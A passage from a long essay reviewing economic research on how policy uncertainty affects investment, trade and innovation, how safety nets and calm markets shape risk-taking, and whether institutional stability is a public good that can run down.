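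In *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles* (2012), Julio and Yook studied listed firms in 48 countries from 1980 to 2005. Many of the firms were American (Cato Institute, 2011). In the published version, firms invested 4.8% less on average in election years than in other years, after allowing for economic conditions and growth opportunities. An earlier version also found that firms held 5.4% more cash in the year before an election.

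Elections affect other things besides firms' expectations. A government may spend more before a vote, for example, and officials may put off decisions. But the fall in investment was larger when the result was close and in politically sensitive industries, where more depended on the result, which suggests that uncertainty played a part. The fall was also larger in parliamentary systems, but this is weaker evidence because a prime minister who can choose the date may call an election just before an expected downturn. Investment would then fall because of both the election and the downturn.

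The theory also predicts that firms will catch up on investment once they know who has won. Marcelin, in *Political Regimes, Investment and Electoral Uncertainty*, found that investment in fixed assets fell by up to 2% during presidential elections and by 4.44% when countries elected a president and a legislature together. It rose again after the vote, but not by enough to make up the loss. By then it was apparently too late for some projects, or firms had dropped them.

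### The end of a tariff threat

A trade agreement let economists study what happens when a threat disappears but the rules in force barely change. From 1980, the United States charged China the low tariffs it offered most trading partners, but had to renew them every year. In the 1990s, after the Tiananmen Square protests, Congress voted each year on whether to withdraw them, and the House of Representatives passed such a bill three times. China never lost the low tariffs, which averaged 4% in 2000 and would have averaged 31% without renewal. The threat ended when China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001 and the United States made the low tariffs permanent.

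This threat was much greater for some products than for others, so Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, compared the growth of Chinese exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005 across 3,211 narrowly defined industries. Exports grew about a fifth more in the two-thirds of industries that had faced the larger threats than in the remaining third. Differences in tariff changes, transport costs and broad industry trends did not explain the result.

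Most of their other tests asked whether something besides the threat could have caused the growth:

- If Chinese factories had simply become better at making these products, exports to the European Union and Japan should have followed the same pattern. They did not.
- If Americans had simply wanted more of these products, imports from other countries should have followed it too. They did not, even for Taiwan, which joined the WTO a month after China but had never faced an annual vote.
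- If the trend had begun earlier, it should have appeared between 1996 and 1999. The difference became significant only in 2002.

Handley and Limão also tested whether the threat of tariffs made firms wait to start exporting. A firm that must pay to find distributors and meet foreign standards before it can export loses that money if tariffs then shut it out. Handley and Limão identified industries with high entry costs by how persistently their products were exported from year to year. Ending the tariff threat raised exports in those industries but had no detectable effect where entry costs were low.

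"Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare" (Handley and Limão, 2017) estimates that removing the threat of higher US tariffs on Chinese goods accounted for about a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States from 2000 to 2005. For US consumers, the benefit was equivalent to a permanent tariff cut of 13 percentage points.

Removing the threat of higher tariffs, however, lowers the average tariff exporters expect as well as reducing uncertainty. If exporters had thought there was a 10% chance of losing the low tariffs, they would have expected an average tariff of 6.7%, compared with the guaranteed 4%. Handley and Limão separated the two effects in their model and attributed a large part of the change to greater certainty alone.

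Alessandria, Choi and Ruhl, in *Trade-Policy Dynamics*, suggest another possible cause: trade responds slowly to reform. In earlier research, the long-run response to lower trade barriers was more than three times the short-run response. The products with the most to lose from non-renewal in 2000 had also gained the most from the low tariffs in 1980, so trade in them might still have been growing in response to those tariffs. The lack of any such pattern in the late 1990s counts against this as the whole explanation, but slow adjustment could still make the estimate of a third too high.

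### Innovation

A firm deciding what to invent may care more about knowing which party will govern than about which party wins. Bhattacharya, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *What Affects Innovation More*, give the example of an energy company that could develop either better solar cells or better pumps for fracking. Either may pay off under the right government, but the company may do best to wait until after the election to choose.

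One study compared the effects of policy and policy uncertainty on innovation, using US patents by inventors from 43 countries between 1976 and 2010. It classified policy by whether the government was left, right or centre, and used national elections to measure policy uncertainty. Nearly all of its measures of innovation fell significantly in the year after an election, and a separate test of close presidential elections found the same pattern. The drop was larger for influential patents and for patents that did not build on a company's own earlier work. Fewer inventors filed patents, and companies spent less on research and development.

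The government's political orientation, by contrast, made no consistent difference to patenting. In 35 of the 43 countries, no orientation was clearly better. Policy could still matter substantially. In the average country, patenting was 11.3% below trend under right-wing governments and 2.4% below it under left-wing ones. That gap cannot be distinguished from chance, but it is too large to dismiss. "Left" and "right" are also crude proxies for patent law, research budgets and other policies that affect inventors.

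China's stock market regulators created a sharper test when they occasionally suspended new listings, leaving firms that already had approval to wait for an unknown length of time. Cong and Howell's *Policy Uncertainty and Innovation* found that these delays reduced innovation while they lasted and for years after the firms had listed, whereas investment in buildings and equipment fell only temporarily. The delays also kept firms from raising money, but a shortage of money would not easily explain why innovation stayed low after they had raised it.

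Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Economic Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Innovation*, found the opposite among listed Chinese firms, which innovated more when policy uncertainty was high between 2007 and 2017. A national uncertainty index can rise at the same time as research subsidies or competition, so this result is weaker evidence than a comparison of delayed listings. It could also reflect small first steps that uncertainty can encourage, such as a patent that lets a firm decide later whether to invest further.

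### Foreign investment and the cost of 2025

Building a factory abroad is expensive to reverse and exposes a company to the trade policy of at least two governments. Ahir, Bettarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond trade barriers*, examined investment from 243 countries and territories in 35 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, between 1985 and 2023. They compared the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in actual trade restrictions with the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in uncertainty about future ones.

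| Effect on foreign investment, as a share of the average flow | Tighter trade restrictions | More doubt about trade policy |
|---|---|---|
| In the same year | About 10% lower | Almost 40% lower |
| One year later | About 15% lower | About 50% lower |

The effect of uncertainty about tariffs remained significant five years later. Ahir and colleagues suggest that a company can calculate the cost of an actual tariff, but when a tariff is only possible, it does not know which products the government will choose, how long the tariff will last or whether other countries will retaliate. The effects of both tariffs and uncertainty about them were smaller in countries with stable exchange rates and in those whose governments supported demand during downturns.

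A standard deviation measures how much each index usually varies, and the two amounts need not be equally serious, so this comparison does not show that uncertainty is always worse than a tariff. The study also follows investment between pairs of countries, so a fall may partly mean that companies invested somewhere else. *Multinational investment activity under policy uncertainty in host and competing countries* documents such a shift in US companies' new foreign operations from 2003 to 2021. Uncertainty in a country deterred investment there, while uncertainty in rival destinations increased it. From around 2015, conditions in the rival destinations mattered more.

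In 2025 policy uncertainty reached almost 3.5 times its historical average, the highest level on record, mainly because of volatile trade policy, including the "Liberation Day" tariffs the United States announced on 2 April. Oxford Economics' *The Cost of Uncertainty* (2026) estimates that this uncertainty led businesses to cancel or delay US$202 billion of investment across ten economies, counting France, Germany, Italy and Spain as one. The estimate was commissioned by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents businesses and has an interest in persuading governments to be predictable.

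Oxford Economics estimated what investment would have been in 2025 without the surge in uncertainty, based on how investment had moved with the uncertainty index in the past. ICC's *The cost of policy uncertainty on investment* (2026) gives the results by country. Investment was 6.8% lower than it would otherwise have been in Canada and 5.3% lower in Mexico. The United States lost the most investment in dollar terms, US$74 billion, although a boom in AI investment partly hid the loss. The United Kingdom was the least affected.

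The consultancy also estimated that business investment in 2026 could fall by US$380 billion (2.7%) if uncertainty rose further, or rise by US$252 billion (1.8%) if policy became clearer. These figures imply total investment of about US$14 trillion a year, so the 2025 loss was roughly 1.4% of the total.

Nobody can observe what investment would have been without the surge, so the estimate is only as reliable as the historical relationship it is based on. Oxford Economics regards the loss as independent of the policies that governments actually adopted and of other economic problems. A historical correlation alone cannot establish that, especially when tariffs and uncertainty about tariffs rise together. The index was also far above almost anything in the historical data, so the calculation assumes that an extreme rise has the same kind of effect as an ordinary one, only larger. Oxford Economics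 describes the investment as "lost or delayed", while ICC describes it as "erased", which would be true only of projects that never go ahead.

### Why growth held up

The world economy slowed only modestly in 2025 despite record policy uncertainty. That November, the International Monetary Fund reported that its own measure of policy uncertainty had recently reached a monthly record, while its measure of economic sentiment stayed above its historical average. Either the index or the theory that uncertainty slows growth seems to be wrong.

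Part of the answer is that the lost investment was small relative to the world economy, which produces more than US$110 trillion a year. Even if Oxford Economics is exactly right, the loss was less than 0.2% of output and would barely show in growth figures. The larger effects that Ahir and colleagues found are harder to reconcile with 2025, because global foreign investment rose that year, according to United Nations figures in Semafor's *Global foreign investment ticks up but outlook is cloudy* (2026). The United States remained the top destination but received less than in 2024.

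The IMF's measure, which uses reports on 71 countries by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, also reached a record high, so newspaper exaggeration may have contributed to the rise in measured uncertainty but cannot fully explain it. Both measures count the word "uncertain" and its variants, so both would rise if journalists and analysts had started to use the word more freely, even if firms' beliefs had not changed. The students' check of the newspaper index ended with articles from 2012, so it cannot show whether usage has changed since then.

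Firms may also have adapted. The IMF credits businesses' adaptability, along with better economic policies, for the resilience of 2025. ICC attributes China's relatively small loss to firms that have lived with volatile policy since 2018, but it gives no separate evidence of how they changed. Stronger evidence is that foreign investment in the United States fell in a year when the world total rose, as would happen if companies moved projects instead of abandoning them. In that case, a country can be harmed by its unpredictable policy even when the world as a whole is not.

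The damage may be delayed. Jonathan Ostry, a member of Ahir's team, estimates that the effect of trade policy uncertainty on foreign investment peaks about two years after the uncertainty rises, according to the University of Toronto's Munk School. For the surge of early 2025, the peak would come in 2027. Trade can even increase at first. Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2019), in *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, found that firms build up stocks before a feared tariff, so trade may hold up and then fall sharply even if the tariff never comes. But delay cannot be the whole explanation, because Ahir and colleagues found that most of the fall in foreign investment came in the first year.

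The remaining possibility is that slumps often cause policy uncertainty, rather than result from it. In 2008 and 2009, much of the uncertainty arose because a financial collapse forced governments to improvise. In 2025, much of it came from a government's own choices while the economy was still growing. If recessions account for part of the historical link between the index and investment, forecasts based on that link would overstate the damage in a year with uncertainty but no recession. The IMF's figures fit this explanation well, since the record uncertainty and the positive sentiment were both measured from the same analysts' reports.

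Reverse causation therefore probably explains more of the puzzle than bad measurement does. It also means the US$202 billion estimate may be too high. It does not explain the findings on elections or China's entry to the WTO, because a weak economy did not create the uncertainty in those cases. The effects of elections are moderate enough that an economy can keep growing despite them.

### Policy and other institutions

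Nearly all of these studies measure doubt about what governments will do, which is narrower than doubt about institutions. If employers stopped trusting university degrees, newspapers might publish hundreds of articles about graduates' uncertain economic prospects, but the index would count only those that also mentioned Congress, regulation or another of its policy terms. Baker and colleagues have separate indexes for eleven areas of policy, such as taxes, health care and trade, but none for courts, property rights or professional norms.

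Most of the studies also follow listed companies, which employ only about a third of private-sector workers in the United States. Someone deciding whether to train as a pharmacist cannot respond to policy uncertainty by moving a factory or hiring a lobbyist, as a large company can. That person might react more strongly than a company would, or might not notice the uncertainty at all.

Elections are a particularly poor proxy for institutional instability. Firms waiting for a result are unsure which policies will follow, but they expect the vote to take place, the loser to leave and the winner's laws to apply. Waiting makes sense because the rules for choosing policy are stable. If people stopped trusting those rules, an election would no longer resolve firms' uncertainty. The 4.8% fall in investment provides almost no evidence of how firms would respond to that.

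Baker and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of doubt may be connected because sound institutions make a government's response to a crisis predictable, so a shock to the economy creates less doubt about policy. They did not test this. China's entry to the WTO is closer to a test, because an agreement replaced an annual vote and exporters responded even though the tariffs hardly changed. But that was a single change that made one set of rules more predictable, so it cannot show what happens when many rules become less predictable at once.

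## Whether security leads to useful or reckless risks

The theory of background risk predicts that a nurse who wants to open a café will be bolder if she can safely fall back on her licence. A reform that changes what people can fall back on, without affecting the new business itself, is a good test of this prediction. France and Canada each introduced such a reform around 2001, and both reforms led more people to start businesses. However, people who feel secure may also take risks that end badly for themselves or for others.

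### Unemployment benefits for founders

Until 2001, unemployed people in France who started a business lost their unemployment benefits, even if the business soon failed. Hombert, Schoar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?*, studied a reform that removed this penalty. If a new business earned less than the founder's benefits, the unemployment agency now made up the difference. If the business failed, the founder could claim any remaining benefits for up to three years.

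Hombert and colleagues compared 290 industries, because unemployment offices began to publicise the reform in 2002, during a downturn, and a simple comparison of France before and after would be misleading. Unemployed people tend to start one-person businesses, so the reform should have mattered most in industries where sole proprietors start many of the new firms, such as taxi driving, and least in industries such as film production. The number of new firms grew 12 to 14 percentage points more in the quarter of industries with the most sole proprietors than in the quarter with the fewest. Sales did not grow significantly faster in the first group, so a boom in those industries is unlikely to explain the difference. New firms also took on no more bank debt than before, which suggests that easier credit was not the cause.

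If people know in advance how good they are at business, insurance will mostly attract weaker founders, whom the risk had rightly put off. If nobody can tell without trying, it will attract cautious people who are about as able as existing founders. The French evidence favours the second possibility. In the industries most exposed to the reform, new firms were not significantly more likely to close within two years or less likely to hire, and their founders were about as well educated as before.

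These averages could hide some weak firms, because the reform created only about one in eight of the new firms in the most exposed industries. Normally, 25% of new firms hired someone within two years, and Hombert and colleagues could rule out a fall of 2.5 percentage points in that share. But a slightly smaller fall would mean that the additional firms were nearly 20 points less likely to hire. The closure figures are more reassuring, because the same arithmetic puts the additional firms' closure rate at most about 5 points above the usual 16%.

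The new firms created between 9,000 and 24,000 jobs a year, but small established firms in the same industries lost about 8,000. Hombert and colleagues could not distinguish the overall effect on employment from zero. The clearer gain was in productivity, since workers in new firms each produced about €7,000 a year more than workers in the shrinking firms.

Hombert and colleagues treat the reform as insurance for people who dislike risk, but it also raised the average income from starting a business. Suppose someone receives €1,000 a month in benefits and has an idea with a 40% chance of earning €2,000 a month and a 60% chance of earning nothing. Under the old rules, trying the idea meant giving up €1,000 for an average of €800. Under the new rules, the average is €1,400, which would tempt even someone who does not mind risk. Some of the new firms were therefore probably a response to the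 higher average income, and the study cannot separate this effect from that of the insurance.

### A job to return to

The Canadian reform let mothers who gave birth on or after 31 December 2000 take a year off and return to their old jobs, up from about 30 weeks in the average province. The provinces announced the change in November at the earliest, too late for anyone to plan a pregnancy around it, so whether a mother gave birth just before or just after the cutoff was largely a matter of luck.

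*Does Career Risk Deter Potential Entrepreneurs?* (Gottlieb, Townsend and Xu, 2022) compared parents whose first child was born within 60 days of the cutoff. Fathers rarely took leave, so they were used to check for the effects of anything else that changed at the turn of the year. More than five years later, mothers who had qualified for the longer leave were 1.9 percentage points more likely to earn at least half their income from self-employment. Since 4.2% of mothers in the sample did so, this is an increase of about 45%, with a plausible range of 11% to 80%.

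The reform also let mothers receive benefits for longer, so money might explain the result. Quebec offers a test because it already guaranteed 70 weeks of leave, so its mothers gained only the longer benefits. Gottlieb and colleagues found no significant effect there. The guaranteed job therefore seems to have been necessary, but may not have been enough without some income during the leave.

The effect was concentrated among the women with the most to gain from a guaranteed job, those from industries where people who leave for self-employment and later return tend to take a large pay cut. The additional businesses were mostly in industries where starting up is cheap and failure is common, so women seem to have used the security to try ventures that might well fail.

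The quality of these businesses is harder to judge. The reform increased the number of mothers who ran incorporated businesses and the number who employed staff. But the census data come from 2006, when many of the weakest businesses would already have closed. In most comparisons, Gottlieb and colleagues also could not show that the reform increased strong businesses more than weak ones.

### When lenders bear the loss

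Bankruptcy law can protect founders too, but at their lenders' expense. Under the most common procedure in the United States, people who cannot pay their debts give up assets above an exempt amount but keep all their future earnings. Most states set their own exemptions, and 41 raised theirs between 1994 and 2013, often to protect more of the value of a debtor's home.

Cerqueiro, Penas and Seamans (2019), in *Debtor Protection and Business Dynamism*, found that higher bankruptcy exemptions led to more new firms only in industries that need little money to start. Their earlier draft, *Debtor protection and firm dynamics* (2017), used two comparison groups: states that had not raised their exemptions at the time, and larger firms, which personal bankruptcy law should hardly affect. The total number of new firms did not change significantly. Among firms with fewer than five employees, a 50%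 rise in the exemption increased the rate at which closures destroyed jobs by 7.5%. The damage fell mainly on young firms, took three years to appear and persisted.

The two versions differ on why this happened. In the draft, firms founded before and after a rise in the exemption were equally likely to fail, which pointed to a shortage of credit. The published article also reports evidence that weaker firms entered the market. If that is right, bankruptcy protection attracted worse founders, whereas French unemployment benefits apparently did not.

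Other evidence also suggests that lenders cut back. *It's not (only) personal, it's business* reports that banks lent businesses 1–2% less after states raised their exemptions, in a sample of 70 increases between 2006 and 2018. According to *How does personal bankruptcy law affect startups?*, owners of middling wealth whose assets became fully protected received less credit, and their firms survived less often. Poorer and richer owners suffered no such harm, presumably because lenders could never have seized much from the poorer ones and could still seize a good deal from the richer ones.

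Lenient bankruptcy law has had better results in Europe. *Personal Bankruptcy Law, Wealth and Entrepreneurship* examines Germany's introduction of debt relief in 1999 and finds that it encouraged less wealthy people to start businesses, despite higher interest rates. *Fresh start policies and small business activity* finds that a similar reform in Spain in 2015 led to more very small firms and more investment by them, but had no effect on their employment. It also led to more bankruptcies and closures. Before the reform, individuals had almost no way to clear their debts. The first protection a country offers may do more good than additions to an already generous system.

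### How calm makes finance fragile

Lenders who expect to lose money can restrain borrowers, but the economist Hyman Minsky thought this restraint weakens when good times last long enough. In *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992), he sorted borrowers into three groups. Hedge borrowers can pay both interest and principal from their income. Speculative borrowers can pay the interest but need new loans to replace those that fall due. Ponzi borrowers cannot pay even the interest from their income, so they must borrow more or sell assets.

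Suppose three people each borrow 100 to buy a building and must repay 5 a year plus interest. A rise in interest rates can move a borrower into a different group, even if the building earns as much as before.

| Yearly income from the building | Interest at 5% | Interest at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Hedge | Hedge |
| 7 | Speculative | Ponzi |
| 4 | Ponzi | Ponzi |

An economy of hedge borrowers can usually absorb a shock. But Minsky argued that long prosperity shifts it towards speculative and Ponzi borrowing. Businesspeople are enthusiasts by temperament and bankers are sceptics, but bankers also make their living by selling debt and are always inventing new kinds. Each year that borrowers repay presumably makes it harder for sceptical bankers to refuse the next loan.

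Borrowers also depend on each other. In Minsky's simplest model, total profits equal total investment, so a firm can repay its debts only if other firms keep investing. If the authorities raise interest rates to fight inflation, speculative borrowers become Ponzi borrowers, many of them have to sell assets at the same time, and prices collapse even without an outside shock. Minsky called the drift from stable to unstable finance a theorem, but the 1992 paper contains no proof or measurements of it.

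### Calm markets and banking crises

Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested the idea on 60 countries, with data for Britain and the United States going back to 1800. Their sample contains about 3,700 yearly observations and 259 banking crises. They measured calm by how much share prices swung from month to month (volatility), and compared each year's volatility with the country's own trend. To avoid hindsight, they calculated the trend only from data available at the time.

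After controlling for income, inflation, government debt and political institutions, the level of volatility did not predict crises, but long periods of unusually low volatility did. If volatility averaged one percentage point below its trend for five years, the chance of a banking crisis beginning rose by about one percentage point. That is a large increase, since a typical rich country has such a crisis only once every 37 years. The effect was weaker after a single calm year. It was also weaker after ten, perhaps because people eventually stop regarding the calm as unusual.

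Danielsson and colleagues also checked whether borrowing was higher when volatility was low, as Minsky's argument requires. Their credit data cover 37 countries since the 1960s, and their data on bank leverage, the ratio of assets to owners' capital, cover 31 countries since the 1980s. When volatility was 1% further below its trend, excess credit was 0.73% higher and excess leverage 0.63% higher.

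This evidence is weaker than the Canadian study, because no cutoff date or similar rule determined which countries had calm markets. An economic boom might both calm share prices and increase borrowing. Danielsson and colleagues also found no significant relationship before 1914, or in a smaller sample of 24 countries between 1967 and 2006. They attribute the second result to having too few crises to study. That is plausible, but it means the finding depends on a long and varied sample.

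### Insurance, calm and shared risks

The French and Canadian reforms and the banking data involve different kinds of security. Unemployment benefits and a guaranteed job are still there after a business fails. Investors in a calm market have no such guarantee, and the calm ends just when borrowers most need it. In terms of Bernanke's urn, each quiet year adds another white marble and makes investors more confident. But if they then borrow more, they change the odds, and past marbles become a poor guide to future ones.

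It also matters who bears the loss. A French founder who failed still lost time and savings, and the agency paid no more than the benefits it would have owed anyway. American lenders who expected to lose more in bankruptcies lent less. A modern bank's shareholders can lose only what they invested, and depositors or taxpayers may have to cover the rest. Before 1914, when most banks were partnerships whose owners typically risked their own fortunes, calm markets did not predict crises. That may be because the owners bore the losses, but stock markets were also much less important then, which alone could explain the result.

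Another difference is whether the risks are independent. Suppose 1,000 people start unrelated businesses, each with a 16% chance of failing. About 160 will fail, and rarely fewer than 135 or more than 185, so an insurer can plan for the losses much as Knight's champagne producer planned for burst bottles. Now suppose all 1,000 have borrowed to buy similar property, and there is a 16% chance that property prices will collapse and ruin them all. The average number of failures is still 160, but no ordinary insurer could cover the losses if prices collapsed. Taxi drivers and plumbers in France were closer to the first group, and banks in a credit boom are closer to the second. None of these studies tests the explanations against each other, so it is unclear how much each one matters.

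A safety net is only a small part of institutional stability, so these results apply only partly to the rest. The French and Canadian reforms made particular rules more generous without making rules in general more predictable. Founders in France had to trust that the agency would still be paying in three years, and mothers in Canada had to trust that their employers would obey the law. Such trust was reasonable in both countries. The studies support the idea that security in one part of life encourages risk-taking in another, but they cannot show how many businesses people would give up on if courts or licences became less reliable.

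A rule that has not changed for a long time can protect people against loss, as insurance does, or merely encourage them to take risks, as a calm market does. A pharmacist whose licence is protected by law can go to court if an official takes it away. A property developer who relies on a tax break may have no better assurance than its twenty-year history. If a whole industry has borrowed because it expects the tax break to continue, repeal could ruin many firms at once, and the damage would be worse because the rule's long stability had encouraged the borrowing.

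Dependable institutions need not make banking crises more likely, as calm markets did in a study by Danielsson and colleagues. In the same study, countries that scored higher for free and well-regulated political competition had fewer crises.

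## Whether institutional stability is a public good that can run down

A baker signs a ten-year lease because courts reliably enforce leases, but she pays nobody for that reliability. The shop next door can also count on it without paying. Predictable institutions therefore seem to be a public good. This is a problem for the argument that rapid AI-driven change depletes institutional stability, because something that use does not diminish should not run out.

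### Two tests

Paul Samuelson founded the modern theory of public goods in 1954 with a short paper on "collective consumption goods" (Pickhardt 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”*). His test was whether one person's consumption leaves less for others. Richard Musgrave's later work did much to add a second test to the textbook definition, whether it is hard to exclude people from the good. According to *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, the full definition is highly restrictive because it requires that everyone in a community has equal access to the good and that serving an extra user costs nothing.

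Predictability mostly passes Samuelson's test for a public good, because a hundred firms can plan around the same dependable contract law and leave just as much of it for the next firm. They may even add to it when they go to court, because the rulings in their disputes show everyone else how the law applies. But a firm that brings a lawsuit takes up a judge's time that nobody else can then use.

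It is easier than it looks to exclude people from the benefits of stable institutions. Before China joined the WTO, for example, its exporters paid the same low US tariffs as most of their competitors but could not be as sure of keeping them. Companies can buy predictability by writing private arbitration into their contracts. Governments can reserve it for special zones, such as the Dubai International Financial Centre, which has its own English-language commercial courts. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer may get little use from a right that a company can depend on.

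Wiśniewski (2012) argued in *On Regime Uncertainty and Legal Entrepreneurship* that investors would have less to fear from sudden changes in property and contract law if entrepreneurs supplied law by contract. Arbitration only partly supports this, because a winner whose opponent refuses to pay usually has to ask a public court to enforce the award.

In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), James Buchanan gave a deeper reason to expect exclusion. A few people who agree to respect each other's property need not respect anyone else's, whereas a lighthouse built by a few fishermen benefits every passing boat. Outsiders may even end up worse off than before, because members who have stopped robbing each other can concentrate on robbing outsiders. Buchanan thought everyone could gain if such groups then negotiated one law for the whole community, but nothing guarantees that they will.

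People who live under the same law also give up different things to follow it. A government can ask those who value a park most to pay more towards it, but it cannot adjust the burden of a law in this way, because that burden depends on what each person would otherwise have done. Buchanan gave the example of stricter vehicle checks to deter car theft, which a poor city resident might welcome and a rich suburbanite might resent. Keeping an old rule can divide people in a similar way, so stability can be a public good among insiders and a burden on everyone else. For example, a planning code that never changes reassures people who own houses, while people who hope to buy one may lose the most from it.

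### Who has called stability a public good

Buchanan linked stability to public goods most directly, writing that a law everyone obeys makes life more stable for all and so "qualifies as a purely public good". DBx conversely called rules that shift with each change of officials a "public bad".

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger extended the idea to the world economy. In *The international economic order*, his book of essays on financial crises, worldwide economic stability is a public good that needs a leader to supply it. No world government can tax countries to pay for stability, so each has a reason to leave the work to others, a problem reflected in the title of his 1986 article, *International Public Good without International Government*. According to MDWiki's *Charles P. Kindleberger*, that work includes long-term lending, keeping exchange rates fairly steady, coordinating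 economic policies and lending in a crisis. Britain did much of it in the nineteenth century and also kept its market open to goods that could not be sold elsewhere, according to Basis Point Insight's *Prepare For The Global Euro* (2025). Kindleberger blamed the instability between the world wars on the lack of any dominant power that was, in Eichengreen's words, "willing and able" to take over (*Hegemonic Stability Theory and Economic Analysis*, 1996).

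The evidence for this theory consists of a few long episodes. *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* lists the usual ones: the gold standard under Britain, the unstable years between the wars, and the American-led system that lasted until 1971. These periods differed in many other ways. Hausken and Plümper (1997), in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, used game theory to show that several leading countries could supply public goods jointly. According to E-International Relations, the political scientist Robert Keohane thought that institutions built by a dominant power could keep an open economy going after that power declined. If he was right, stability depends partly on institutions inherited from earlier generations.

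More recently, business has adopted the term. The last section of the ICC report with the US$202 billion estimate is titled "Policy certainty as a public good and the case for stability". Oxford Economics recommends that governments treat certainty as a policy tool in its own right. The report's estimates cover only business investment, so they do not show whether people share the benefit widely enough to make certainty a public good.

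If institutional stability is a public good, people might supply too little of it, but they would not use it up by relying on it, just as a lighthouse does not grow dimmer when more ships steer by it. Stability can run down only if it is a stock that people can damage, if it depends on a limited capacity that they share, or if changes made by some people burden others.

### A stock of expectations

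Buchanan thought of law as a stock of capital, like a lighthouse. Vandals who disrupt a fireworks display spoil one evening, but if they bomb a lighthouse, sailors go without it until someone builds another. People expect others to follow the rules because others have done so for years, and each violation gives them less reason to expect it.

Buchanan illustrated the damage with someone who owns capital of 100 that yields 10 a year. If the owner consumes 10 of the capital as well as the year's income, consumption doubles to 20 for one year, and income then falls to 9 a year. To restore the capital, the owner would have to save 10, which is more than a year's income.

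Law is even harder to rebuild, on this view, because it becomes more valuable with age. Buchanan compared it to an asset that yields its full 10% return only after ten years, and perhaps 20% after twenty. A country that replaced its commercial law every nine years would never reach the 10% return. An heir to a private asset has a reason to look after it, but nobody owns the legal order, so each person can gain by breaking a rule while everyone else, including people not yet born, bears most of the loss.

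A stock that rebuilds over time need not run out, however. As an invented example, suppose that confidence in a set of rules can range from 0 to 100. Each year, confidence recovers a tenth of the gap between its current level and 100, and each change to the rules destroys a fifth of current confidence. With one change every ten years, confidence eventually moves between about 72 and 90. With one every two years, it moves within a lower range, about 43 to 54, but does not disappear. Buchanan did not measure how quickly confidence builds or how much of it a typical change destroys. Some changes may destroy none. When the United States raises its tax thresholds by a published formula, for example, taxpayers see the government do what it said it would.

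The idea of capital also gives people a reason to keep rules they would never have chosen. In another of Buchanan's examples, an heir owns an ugly building from 1900 that brings in 10 a year. Other investments pay 15%, but the heir can sell the building only as scrap, for 20, which would earn 3 a year, so the heir does better to keep it. Without this reasoning, Buchanan saw no particular advantage in a stable legal order. Rules should then change as technology does, just as people came to want limits on air pollution once there were cars.

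But the heir keeps the building because the heir receives the income. Apartheid law made most South Africans poorer and less free, so the comparison gave them no reason to preserve it. Buchanan accepted that a large enough gain could justify scrapping an old rule, but a calculation for society as a whole can hide that one group receives the income while another is made worse off.

A 2026 essay in Social Europe treats the judgement of officials as a stock of capital that AI can deplete. This judgement includes knowing which precedent fits an unusual case or which line in a budget conceals a problem. Experienced staff pass it on to junior colleagues over decades, and much of it is never written down. The essay argues that when AI lets an office do the same work with fewer people, managers cut junior posts first, because AI can most easily match what juniors produce. In its account, the office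 still turns out as many briefings and rulings as before, so its performance figures look healthy, but years later too few people remain who can tell when the system is wrong.

The gains in this account are better documented than the losses. The essay cites a British government trial in which an AI assistant saved each of 20,000 civil servants about 26 minutes a day. It supports the loss of judgement mainly by analogy with airlines, which make pilots keep flying by hand so that they can take over when the automation fails. A loss of skill also would not immediately make an agency less predictable. An office that sends every routine application through the same system might treat applicants more consistently than before, and fail only when the system broke down or an unusual case arrived.

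The essay proposes a "dependency index" to record the gap between what staff can do with AI and without it. Suppose staff handle 90% of test cases correctly with the system and 60% without it. If a better system raises the score with AI to 95%, the gap widens even though nobody has lost any skill. Tracking the score without AI from year to year would be a better way to tell whether the capital is shrinking.

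### The limited time of courts and regulators

Courts, legislatures and regulators need time to absorb change. Their time is a common-pool resource, which means that each use leaves less for others and it is hard to exclude people from using it. Suppose a court can decide 1,000 cases a year. If 900 are filed each year, it hears them all promptly. If 1,200 are filed, it falls 200 further behind each year, and after five years a new litigant waits a year for a hearing. Each extra case delays everyone behind it, but the person who files it has no reason to consider that delay.

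A court backlog is closer to congestion than to depletion. A court gets a new supply of hours each year and cannot save unused hours for later. A government can add capacity by appointing more judges, though training them may take years. The damage is that people cannot find out how the court will apply a new rule until the backlog clears.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, showed that people who share such a resource can often preserve it without a government or a private owner taking control. Economists had once assumed they would ruin it. Ostrom and her colleagues compared case studies of 47 irrigation systems and found that more than 70% of those run by farmers performed well, versus about 40% of those run by governments. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had worked out informal rules about who could fish where. The researchers screened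 more than 500 case studies to find enough that recorded the right details, so these shares may not be typical of all irrigation systems or fisheries.

The successful groups limited who could use the resource, agreed how to divide it, watched each other and punished rule-breakers. Ostrom's team found no group that relied on the strategy from the earlier example, in which each trader responds to one act of cheating by cheating forever. Penalties in long-lasting systems usually started small and increased for repeat offenders. Ostrom later reported that about two-thirds of more than 100 studies supported her list of the conditions under which shared resources survive.

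Ostrom's laboratory experiments show what happens without those conditions. Eight people who could not communicate each decided how many tokens to put into a shared resource. The group would have earned most by putting in a total of 36 tokens. Theory predicted that selfish players would put in 64, and the participants put in even more. When she let people talk to each other, they overused the resource less, even though nothing forced them to keep their word.

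People who file lawsuits are more like the silent participants than the farmers. They rarely know each other, most go to court only occasionally, and a court generally cannot refuse a case because others have filed too many. A small profession that regulates itself is more likely to behave like an irrigation group, because its members meet, can see what the others do and can expel someone.

### When outsiders judge a whole group

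Confidence in a group can be a common-pool resource if people cannot tell its members apart. Suppose employers trust degrees in general but do not know which universities check that students do their own work. Any one university can save money by checking less, and for a while its graduates will benefit from the care other universities take.

Winfree and McCluskey (2005), in *Collective Reputation and Quality*, modelled this problem for food producers. A group's reputation moves gradually towards the average quality of what its members sell, and each member chooses its own quality. In the long run, members stop improving quality when

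extra price from a better reputation = (1 + rN/s) × extra cost of better quality,

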